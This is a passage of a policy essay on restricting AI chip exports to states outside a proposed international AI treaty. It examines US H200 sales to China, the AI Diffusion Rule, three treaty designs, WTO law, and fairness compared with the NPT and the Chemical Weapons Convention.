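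After restricting and then readmitting the weaker H20 in 2025, Washington opened the way for a much better chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

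- The exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Chips imported into the United States on their way to China face a 25% tariff.

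None of these conditions concerns how China regulates AI. The easing depended on the chip's age. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), and the newest chips stayed off limits.

Even so, sales were slow. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* relays a Reuters report that ten companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. On 14 July the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet BIS had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data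 cited in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, a reposted news report.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Together they have about two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. A Chinese buyer therefore needs a willing seller and an import permit from its own government as well as an American licence.

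Meanwhile, the United States was tightening its rules on rented computing. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration came closest to a worldwide system for allocating chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
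|---|---|---|
| Close allies and partners | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | Licences under a national cap, with some exceptions |
| Embargoed countries | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

The basic cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That is about 4% of the computing power of today's largest data centre. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. Companies that met American security standards could also apply for separate, larger allowances.

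The rule's stated purpose in the Federal Register was to get chips to users in places that "do not raise national security or foreign policy concerns". The United States alone judged which places qualified. The results surprised some allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, although the EU is a single market, and Poland was in the middle group despite being a NATO member.

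Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but the caps were never tested in practice. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The new administration said that the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (quoted by Kharon, a company that researches trade risks).

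A treaty would sort countries by what they had agreed to do. The table shows a hypothetical case in which Germany, Poland and China join an AI treaty with a members-only rule, while Japan and Israel stay out.

| State | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No national cap | May buy |
| Poland | National cap | May buy |
| Japan | No national cap | May not buy from members |
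| Israel | National cap | May not buy from members |
| China | Sales presumed denied | The treaty no longer forbids sales |

Poland could improve its position under the treaty simply by joining. Under the American rule, it could double its cap by negotiating, but only the United States could move it into the top group. The treaty would also require the United States to cut off Japan, a close ally and major supplier of chipmaking materials, if Japan refused to join. An American president would find that at least as hard as selling to China.

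### If China joined and met every obligation

A rule copied from the CWC's ban on Schedule 2 sales to non-parties would not oblige the United States to sell chips to China, even if China joined the treaty, declared its data centres, admitted inspectors and kept within every limit on training. China's membership would lift the treaty's ban on sales to it, but American licensing would still apply. The MIRI drafts presume that the international body will approve chip sales to members, but its approval would not oblige the seller's government to allow them.

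If the treaty also had a clause like Article XI, China would argue that refusing chips to a compliant member was incompatible with it. The United States would answer that its controls deal with other dangers. The strength of that answer depends on the American reason:

| American reason for refusing | Would China's compliance remove it? |
|---|---|
| Unsafe frontier models | Largely, if inspectors can check the limits |
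| Weapons design and other military uses | Only if the treaty restricts these uses and inspectors can detect them |
| Surveillance and other human rights abuses | Only if the treaty covers them |
| Keeping a large technological lead | No |
| Keeping enough chips for American buyers | No |

Of the goals of export controls, preserving the US lead over China is the hardest to reconcile with a treaty. More chips would help China catch up even if it fully complied, so a US government with this goal would always have a reason to refuse to export them. Limits on training in both countries would make a lead in frontier models less important, but chips would still help each side run more AI workers and military systems. To promise China normal access to chips, the United States would have to accept a smaller lead in return for inspections and limits on Chinese AI.

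Such a promise would also be hard to ratify, since 34 of the 100 senators could block the treaty. Many members of Congress already object to selling China a chip that is two generations old.

China has limited imports of the H200, so it might not buy many advanced chips even if it were allowed to. A right to buy them would still be valuable as insurance, because Chinese companies could turn to foreign chips if Huawei's fell short. But China would value that right much less if the United States could withdraw it whenever relations worsened.

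### What each design would offer

The joining rule used so far assumes that members can buy all the chips they want. To compare treaty designs, let a be the share of the restricted supply that a state would actually receive as a member, and b the share it would receive from the same suppliers if it stayed out. The trade benefit of joining is then:

s × V × (1 − r) × (a − b)

As an example with invented numbers, a state in China's position might have s = 0.95, V = 100, r = 0.4 and C = 30. If members sell nothing to non-parties, b = 0.

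| Design | Share received as a member | Trade benefit of joining | Does it exceed C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty as a minimum, with national controls added | 20% every year | 11.4 | No |
| Right of access for compliant members | 100% every year | 57 | Yes |
| Staged easing | 20% in the first year, rising to 100% in the fifth | 34.2 on average | Yes, narrowly |

Sales to non-parties weaken every treaty design. If the United States kept licensing chips to this state as a non-party, so that b was 0.2, the treaty as a minimum would offer it no trade benefit, and staged easing would offer only 22.8. American negotiators would therefore have to decide whether to license sales like those of the H200 now or save them as a concession for a treaty.

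### The treaty as a minimum

Under this design, members would refuse to supply non-parties and could also refuse to supply one another on national grounds. The CWC and the Australia Group together work this way. The United States would have the strongest reason to favour this design, because it could join without giving up any of its current export controls. Allies that already buy freely would lose nothing, and their governments could keep acting on intelligence about particular buyers.

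China would have little reason to join for the chips. India, Vietnam and the Gulf states would also hesitate, since they would have to admit inspectors and would still depend on Washington's goodwill. Many would remember the Australia Group's 1992 promise. The treaty could still attract them for other reasons, such as American limits on frontier AI, but then the chip rule would do little to recruit them.

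The treaty could give members some protection against refusals without guaranteeing them access. For example, it could require a government that refuses another member to give its reasons within 30 days and report the refusal to the treaty organisation. Article XI has no such procedure, which is one reason the dispute over it has lasted so long.

### A right of access

A government cannot easily promise that a private company will sell. Nvidia, for example, stopped shipping to China while American policy still allowed it. A right of access would therefore mean that governments could refuse to license a sale to a compliant member only on grounds listed in the treaty. An independent body would have to certify compliance and decide disputes. If the seller's government did both, the right would leave the current system unchanged.

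The treaty would also need a rule for shortages. American policy on the H200 puts domestic customers first, and every supplier country would want to do the same. Members might instead agree that export controls could not reduce any member's share of orders during a shortage. Nvidia could still favour its largest customers, most of which are American.

China, India and Poland would have the most to gain from this design, India and Poland because they would not have to fear another set of national caps. The Emirates would gain less because they already have favourable terms. The United States would have the strongest reason to refuse, followed by Taiwan and Japan, which would worry that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces. An exception for military uses would reassure them, but a broad one would let any supplier refuse any sale. Inspectors would have to tell a weapons laboratory's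 computing from a car maker's, which is harder than measuring the size of a training run.

The right could also be reciprocal. China accounts for 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for chip controls, and it has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027. If members could not withhold chips or these minerals from compliant members, the United States would get some security of mineral supply in return for its promise not to withhold chips. The United States might still judge that chips were worth far more to China than gallium was to American industry.

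### Staged easing

The third possibility is to increase access as inspectors gain confidence. An illustrative schedule for China might be:

1. China declares its large data centres and inspectors confirm the list. Members may then sell it 200,000 chips of the H200's class a year.
2. Inspectors account for all the declared chips for two years. The limit rises to a million a year.
3. After five years in all without a serious breach, members remove the limit and allow sales of their newest chips.

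The schedule differs from current American policy, which makes chips available to China as they age. China would be denied even an older chip if inspections failed, and could be allowed a newer one if they succeeded. This would give China a continuing reason to comply, and the United States could stop before exporting its best chips.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked in a similar way. International inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had removed centrifuges and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, and the United States and the European Union lifted many sanctions the same day. Other restrictions were to end in later years. But the United States withdrew in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping within the limits. China would study that history before dismantling anything or opening it to inspectors in return for chips due five years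 later.

The agreement also had a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring United Nations sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that the UN arms embargo on Iran came back into force that year. A chip treaty could likewise stop sales above the first-stage limit after a complaint unless members voted to continue them. This rule would reassure the United States but give China another reason for doubt, since one hostile supplier could end the easing of controls.

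Restoring the limits could stop only new deliveries. China would keep the chips it had already bought, which might total 3.4 million by the end of the second stage (400,000 in the first two years and three million in the next three). Members could reduce this risk by delivering chips only to monitored buildings and delivering the most capable ones last.

Under staged easing, both governments would give up less at once than under a right of access, so it is probably the most plausible of the three designs for the United States and China. It would appeal less to a small state with good relations with Washington, because that state might have to wait years for chips it can buy now. The treaty could let states with few chips pass through the stages quickly, because inspectors would have little to count.

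### Why other suppliers would need their own laws

American law already applies to many chips made abroad. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item may need an American licence if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. The H200, for example, is subject to American controls even though TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Members might therefore be tempted to leave enforcement to BIS.

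That would make the treaty only as firm as American policy. If Washington exempted India from the rule while India stayed out of the treaty, Taiwanese companies could immediately sell chips there. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each wrote the ban into their own laws, their companies still could not sell to India after an American exemption. This would partly solve the credibility problem, although the United States could still put heavy pressure on its allies to make the same exemption.

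A right of access would need the same laws for the opposite reason, since every government that controls an essential step in the supply chain would have to accept limits on its power to refuse exports. An American promise to license H200s for China would be worth little if Taiwan could block their export or South Korea could withhold the memory.

The suppliers' existing laws differ. The European Union has a common list of controlled goods, but national governments decide on individual licences. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. BIS expanded American equipment controls that October in an apparent effort to match them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Officials in these countries normally assess the goods, the buyer and the likely use. Their parliaments would have to allow officials by law to refuse a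 licence because the destination country is outside the treaty, and some would also have to create powers over rented computing.

The United States has sometimes pressured allies to adopt its export controls. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to get partner states to apply American restrictions to their own exports of chipmaking equipment. SIPRI reports that some American observers expect this approach to fail unless the United States returns to negotiating with those partners. A treaty would give allied governments an obligation they had agreed to, which is easier to defend at home than compliance with a foreign government's rule.

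### Disagreements inside the control groups

Supplier states already coordinate export controls through four informal groups, which all decide by consensus. Two are the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The third, the Missile Technology Control Regime, covers missiles and drones. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was founded in 1996 and covers conventional arms and other goods with military uses, including semiconductors.

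A list of AI chips would be hard to agree in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the obvious forum for it, because Russia is a member and has been blocking new entries since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China is not a member. It applied to join Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime in the 2000s, but the applications stalled because existing members distrusted its export record, and China then lost interest. The United States has also drawn back from Wassenaar, and in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to meetings there.

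After failing to get controls on semiconductors and quantum computers adopted at Wassenaar, some states worked around the vetoes by putting the controls into national and EU law. Willing suppliers can therefore keep coordinating without a formal decision. This favours using the treaty as a minimum, which requires only compatible national controls. It helps less with a right of access or staged easing, because members would have to agree on when a particular state qualified for chips.

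An AI treaty that required consensus to update its list would have the same weakness as Wassenaar, with worse effects because chips change so quickly. One member could keep a new product off the list for years by voting no. In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each block the council's decisions. Majority voting would prevent a single state from blocking updates, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other governments outvote it on chips. Members could avoid many of these votes by agreeing once that the list covers any chip above a certain TPP or performance density. New chips above those thresholds would then be covered automatically, and members would vote only to change the numbers.

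SIPRI warns that governments, including the United States and China, are damaging trust in export controls by using them to gain leverage in trade disputes. The older groups' lists apply to all destinations and rest on shared security reasons. A members-only rule would depart from that principle by treating non-parties differently, though at least on terms published in advance. SIPRI suggests reviewing China's old applications to the three groups as a modest way to draw it back towards common standards. The response of the groups' members would be an early sign of whether they could ever agree that China had qualified for advanced chips.

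## Whether the restriction would be discriminatory

A members-only rule treats states differently depending on whether they have joined the treaty. A state that lost its chip supply could complain that the rule broke world trade law, since members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally treat one another alike. It could also complain that the rule was unfair, even if it was lawful.

Suppose the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Kenya have joined an AI treaty with a members-only rule, and Egypt has not. All five belong to the WTO. An Egyptian university orders 2,000 H100s, and the United States refuses the export licence solely because Egypt is outside the treaty.

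### Equal treatment and export bans

The WTO's rules on goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to a product bound for one country must give it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product bound for every other WTO member. The United States would appear to break this rule by licensing H100s for Kenya, a treaty member, while refusing them to Egypt, a non-member. It could reply that Egypt would get the same treatment as soon as it joined the treaty. But requiring Egypt to join is a condition, and a condition that shuts out a whole country would be hard to defend.

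Article XI prohibits bans and other restrictions on exports, apart from duties, taxes and charges. *An Analysis of Export Restriction Rules and Proposals Under the WTO* (Al Ahbabi, Al Shaikh and colleagues, 2018) notes an exception for temporary restrictions that prevent or relieve a critical shortage. That exception might cover a government that temporarily keeps scarce chips at home, but not one that permanently refuses to supply Egypt. Under Article XIII, a government that restricts exports of a product to one member must similarly restrict exports of it to all other countries.

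The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in International Trade Law* examined a comparable measure, U.S. limits on electronic waste exports, and found that it might violate all three articles. The university's case would probably lead to the same finding at this stage, so the United States would need an exception.

Many governments already restrict exports because a treaty requires it. They must report these restrictions to the WTO every two years and may name the outside agreement behind them. According to the WTO, several have listed measures under the Montreal Protocol and the convention on trade in endangered species. But reporting a restriction does not make it lawful, and no WTO panel has ruled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on trade with non-parties. Egypt and Israel could have challenged that ban but never have, perhaps because little trade is at stake.

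Rautenbach and Kumar argue that the CWC fits the spirit of the GATT, since the CWC's preamble expresses a wish to promote free trade in chemicals. This helps defend the treaty as a whole, but Egypt could answer that the treaty still cuts off Egyptian trade.

### The general exceptions

Article XX of the GATT allows measures that would otherwise break the agreement's rules if they serve certain aims, the most relevant here being the protection of human life or health. The measure must be necessary for that aim, and WTO judges ask whether a less restrictive one would work as well. Egypt could suggest that the United States instead sell it chips with slow connections, which are of little use for training large models, or make inspections of the university's data centre a condition of the sale.

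A measure that passes this test must also satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The best-known ruling on that clause concerned a US ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had insisted on essentially the same programme as its own. The United States then negotiated more widely and agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective. In 2001 the WTO rejected a second challenge, this time to the revised measure.

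The members would have to make a serious effort to negotiate with Egypt before cutting it off from chips. The Congressional Research Service reaches a similar conclusion about electronic waste. The members would also need to consider any safeguards Egypt had adopted without joining. If Egypt let inspectors into its data centres and kept its training runs within the treaty's limits, it could argue that the same conditions prevailed there as in Kenya. A rule based on certified compliance would therefore be easier to defend than one based on membership alone, if non-members could apply for certification.

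The members' own conduct would matter too. If the United States refused a university 2,000 chips on the grounds that unsupervised AI was dangerous, while American companies trained much larger models without inspection, a panel might well doubt the stated aim. The United States would have a stronger defense if the treaty also bound American companies.

### The security exception

Under Article XXI, a government may take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States has long argued that the words "which it considers" leave the decision entirely to the government concerned, so that no panel may review it. The action must, however, fall into one of three groups:

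- action relating to nuclear materials
- action relating to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment
- action taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations

In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it, and the GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. For decades afterwards, governments seldom relied on the security exception in formal disputes, which *Security Exception in WTO Law* describes as a culture of restraint. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, examines the Czechoslovak case among others and concludes that governments' practice does not support an entirely self-judging exception.

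The first WTO ruling on the security exception came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine its security measures. The panel rejected that argument, as METI, Japan's trade ministry, recounts. It decided for itself whether an emergency existed, but let Russia define its own security interests as long as Russia did so in good faith and the measures were a plausible way to protect them. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) points out that the ruling still lets later panels look for abuse of the exception.

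In December 2022 the United States lost several WTO cases on this point. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had challenged its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which it justified partly by a worldwide glut of steel. The panels held that an emergency in international relations must affect those relations about as gravely as a war would, and that the glut did not. Another panel ruled similarly against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China".

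The Egyptian university's order would fit the exception poorly on these readings. Egypt and the United States are on good terms, and a university is not a military establishment. Washington could refuse a particular sale if it had evidence that the chips would reach the Egyptian army, but a members-only rule would also block sales to buyers nobody suspects. The members might argue that the danger from AI is itself an emergency. That argument would be new, because the emergencies that panels have accepted arose from conflict between states.

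Article XXI has a separate provision for action that governments take under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. Treaty members would have a much stronger defence if the Security Council ordered states to withhold chips from non-parties, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto such an order.

### Rented computing

If the university rented the chips from a data centre in the Netherlands, no goods would cross a border, and the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would apply. The GATS covers services that a company in one country supplies to a customer in another.

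Egypt's claim would be weaker under the services agreement, which has no general ban on export restrictions like the GATT's Article XI. The agreement's equal-treatment rule protects foreign services and their suppliers, but the university would be a customer. An Egyptian software company that rented chips to serve clients in Europe could plausibly argue that the ban put it at a disadvantage against Kenyan competitors. Egypt would have a better case if members were also forbidden to rent from data centres in Egypt, because that would exclude Egyptian suppliers directly.

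Some measures fall under both the GATT and the GATS. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for hardware because of the service that somebody will provide with it. According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to regulate the service itself. A government challenging the rule could make claims about the chips under the GATT and about the rental service under the GATS.

The services agreement has its own general and security exceptions, in Articles XIV and XIV *bis*. The security exception closely follows the GATT's wording. The Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a law school teaching unit, asks students why the drafters copied a text nearly fifty years old. Panels would probably read the two security exceptions in much the same way.

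### China's case and the missing court of appeal

China began a WTO case (DS615) against the American chip controls on 12 December 2022, two months after BIS issued them. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a page from the US Trade Representative's office, lists China's claims, including breaches of Articles I and XI of the GATT and of the GATS article on how governments regulate services. Taiwan and Russia asked to join the talks, and Taiwan cited its companies' 26% share of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. In its reply, the USTR repeated the American position that the WTO cannot review matters of national security.

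A complaining government may request a panel if talks have failed after 60 days. In January 2026, more than three years after China complained, the USTR still listed the case as pending and recorded no panel. China has probably held back because a victory would achieve little. It also restricts its own exports, such as gallium, so a strict ruling on the security exception could be used against it.

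The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for years. SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, a reposted WTO release from February 2026, records the 95th failed attempt to start new appointments, on a proposal from 130 members. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing it. The United States did this with the 2022 rulings, and the Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* notes that only one panel report on the security exception has been adopted.

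So if Egypt won its case, the United States could appeal and keep refusing to supply the chips. Even a final WTO ruling would only allow Egypt to retaliate against American trade, and could not force Nvidia to deliver them. The legal risk would be greater for some American allies, because the European Union, Japan and China have all joined a substitute appeals arrangement. If China stayed outside the treaty, it could obtain a binding ruling against a Dutch or Japanese refusal to supply it.

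### The diamond waiver

WTO members can also permit a trade restriction in advance. They did so for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop the sale of rough diamonds that finance civil wars. Participating governments certify their diamonds and trade them only with one another, a members-only rule much like the one proposed for chips.

The scheme began in 2003 with the support of 52 governments. The WTO agreed by consensus to a waiver letting participants refuse diamonds from outside the scheme, citing the "extraordinary humanitarian nature of this issue", as JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, reported at the time. By 2011 the waiver covered the EU and 19 other WTO members, according to the European Commission (2011). It was extended in July 2018 until the end of 2024, according to a list of waivers from WITA (2020), a trade association in Washington. A request for another extension was on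 the agenda of the WTO's General Council in December 2024, as Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) records. Governments rely on the waiver in their reports to the WTO. The WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5105 (v.7)* cites it to justify letting traders export rough diamonds only to places where the scheme applies or that the scheme permits.

A waiver for chips would remove Egypt's legal claim, and it could cover rented computing as well as goods. But it would be much harder to obtain than the diamond waiver. The WTO's founding agreement requires exceptional circumstances and the votes of three quarters of the members (125 of the present 166). In practice members decide by consensus, so Egypt could block the waiver by objecting. A European Union decision on renewing the diamond waiver described that waiver's economic importance to the Union as minimal, which would not be true of a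 waiver for AI chips.

China is the main potential objector to a WTO waiver, so much would depend on whether it had joined the treaty. If it had, it would be requesting the waiver along with the other members. If it had not, the treaty's members would have to get the WTO to break with its practice of consensus and outvote China, or do without a waiver and rely on the exceptions in WTO rules. Waivers also expire, so any excluded state could object again every few years.

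Membership in the Kimberley Process depends on conduct. In 2004 it removed the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could plausibly have mined, and in 2007 it readmitted the country after reforms. If the members of an AI treaty could show that they were equally willing to exclude a cheating member and readmit a reformed one, they would have a better claim that the treaty's purpose was safety.

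### The charge of unfairness

A lawful rule could still be unfair. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If those two and a few of their suppliers wrote an AI treaty, every other state would have to accept terms it had no part in setting or lose a technology it cannot make itself. Buyers in most markets can turn to another seller, but if a members-only rule covered 95% of the supply, a state that refused the terms would have to go almost without.

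Poor states would lose the most. Their companies would have to compete without tools that companies elsewhere use every day, and the states themselves would be easier to attack. Woodward and Rogoyski liken a country that is attacked with frontier models, and cannot obtain them for its own defence, to an underfunded organisation running outdated computers. They cite Costa Rica, whose government declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals locked its systems and demanded a ransom. Because such criminals can work from anywhere, a members-only rule would not stop them from using frontier models, but it might leave the officials trying to stop them without any.

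The danger is still partly in the future. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most successful break-ins exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a government can fix without AI. They worry that the gap will widen as models improve.

China has most often made the political case that such restrictions are discriminatory. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 states had co-sponsored. These texts serve Chinese interests, since China is the main target of American controls, but the number of co-sponsors suggests that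 the complaint appeals to many other states. If China became a founding member of the treaty, with a veto over who gets chips, other states could cite these texts against it.

American allies have complained as well. After the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

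### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

The American rule of November 2026 shows how governments react when another country controls their chip supply. Malaysia's second finance minister said on 25 November that "we will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country set, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Data centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion of investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimated that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027 in the worst case, with six months of disruption to data centres and a quarter of construction postponed.

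The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries. This is an objection to American authority over what third countries' companies do in Malaysia. A treaty that Malaysia had ratified would remove this objection, because the limits would then be Malaysia's own law.

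Malaysia's trade minister raised a more practical problem on the same day. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, and he asked Washington for a list of the buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that two weeks earlier he had promised to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially explained its requirements. It is hard to call a country negligent for failing to trace goods when only the seller and the seller's government know where they went. The chip registry that Belfield and the draft treaties propose would largely solve this if importing governments could see the entries for their own territory.

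Singapore offered to help American officials with checks, although its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said it does not enforce other countries' export controls. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, sales to Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Wong thought the country could manage losing some of the trade in chips that pass through it. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies use, and his government is seeking "trusted access" for those companies.

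Neither government refused to cooperate. But both depend heavily on American chips, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they think the rule fair.

### The nuclear haves and have-nots

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China met that deadline, so no other state can qualify. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

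More than half a century after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes still have their weapons. India has refused to join, arguing mainly that the treaty is discriminatory. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no state that possesses them has joined it.

Belfield accepts that his Secure Chips Agreement might attract the same criticism, that it unfairly divides states allowed a dangerous capability from states denied it. He replies mainly that the alternative is worse, because American controls already affect the whole world market and are likely to last, whereas his agreement would offer excluded states a way to regain access. That is a fair point about China, but it is less persuasive for a state that can buy chips freely today and would lose them under the agreement.

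Another of Belfield's proposals would deepen the divide. He suggests that the United States and its allies could eventually train frontier models together, in a public-private project at secure sites. He thinks this would be more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or to one country. It probably would be, but a small group of allies would still be building the most powerful systems while an agreement limited other states' chips.

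The NPT's defenders say the inequality is worth it, because a state without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either. The notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website say the NPT would probably have failed without the five nuclear powers as central partners, so the draft reserves council seats for the same five states.

This defence is weaker for AI. A nuclear weapon does not help its owner to design medicines or run a bank, so a state that gave up the bomb gave up little income. Frontier AI has both military and commercial uses. A treaty that let only some members build it would therefore give them an economic lead as well as a military one, and the lead might grow every year.

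### Open membership, equal duties and grace periods

Supporters of a members-only rule can reply that every state is free to join. That distinguishes the rule from the AI Diffusion Rule and from the NPT, under which no more states can become recognized nuclear-weapon states. But membership has to be open in practice too. Taiwan could not join without a special clause, and a small state may lack the lawyers and engineers to meet the obligations even if it accepts them all.

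A second reply is that all members would have the same duties. Under the draft treaty just mentioned, no member may build superintelligence or exceed the limits on training. The effects could still be unequal, because American and Chinese companies would begin with most of the world's chips and the best existing models, and a freeze would preserve that lead. But the limits would also constrain those companies far more than anyone else. Most states train no models anywhere near the limits and would give up only the possibility of exceeding them.

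A third reply to the charge of discrimination is to offer grace periods. Delaying a new member's duties would be safer than delaying the ban, because buyers could stockpile chips before a delayed ban took effect. A poor state could join and buy chips immediately, and take three years to set up its full reporting system while international staff did the inspections. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its main limits.

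### Why the chemical rule is easier to defend

The CWC bans chemical weapons for every member. Eight states declared stockpiles after joining, and all had to destroy them. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars destroying its own. When it refuses to sell thiodiglycol to Egypt, it is asking Egypt to give up chemical weapons, as the United States has already done at far greater expense.

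Other features of the Chemical Weapons Convention also make its ban seem less discriminatory. The ban covers only chemicals with limited civilian uses, and no state has a permanent seat or a veto on the OPCW's Executive Council. Seats rotate within regions, although some go to the states with the largest chemical industries. Even so, developing countries have called the Australia Group's extra controls discriminatory, so an AI treaty with a much costlier ban would probably meet more resistance.

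How much of this defence an AI treaty could claim depends on who may build frontier systems under it:

| Who may build frontier systems | Closest precedent | What an excluded state could still object to |
|---|---|---|
| No member | CWC | Losing chips for ordinary civilian work |
| Any member that meets one published standard | Kimberley Process | Only rich states can afford to qualify |
| One project that all members own and govern | None in force | Where the project is, who staffs it and who gets the results |
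| Only named states or an existing alliance | NPT | Permanent second-class status |

Only the first design could share the CWC's main moral advantage. It would still lack the second advantage, because a ban on chips affects hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. Selling slower chips to non-parties with a certificate would bring it closer to the CWC in this respect.

The second design is formally fair, because Kenya could build a frontier model on the same terms as the United States if it met the standard. But Kenya could not afford a training run costing billions of dollars, with or without a treaty, so equal permission would be worth little to it. The drafters would have to show that the standard measured safety and did not simply describe what American companies already do. They could also ensure that Kenya received some of the benefits in another form.

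A treaty that let some members continue frontier work would not follow the CWC's model. Its supporters would have to defend it as the NPT's supporters do, by arguing that everyone is safer when fewer states have the capability. They would also need to set an end date for the privilege, or firm conditions under which other members could share it. The NPT's promise to negotiate disarmament has neither, which is a large part of the complaint from members without nuclear weapons.

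### Technical help and a guaranteed share of computing

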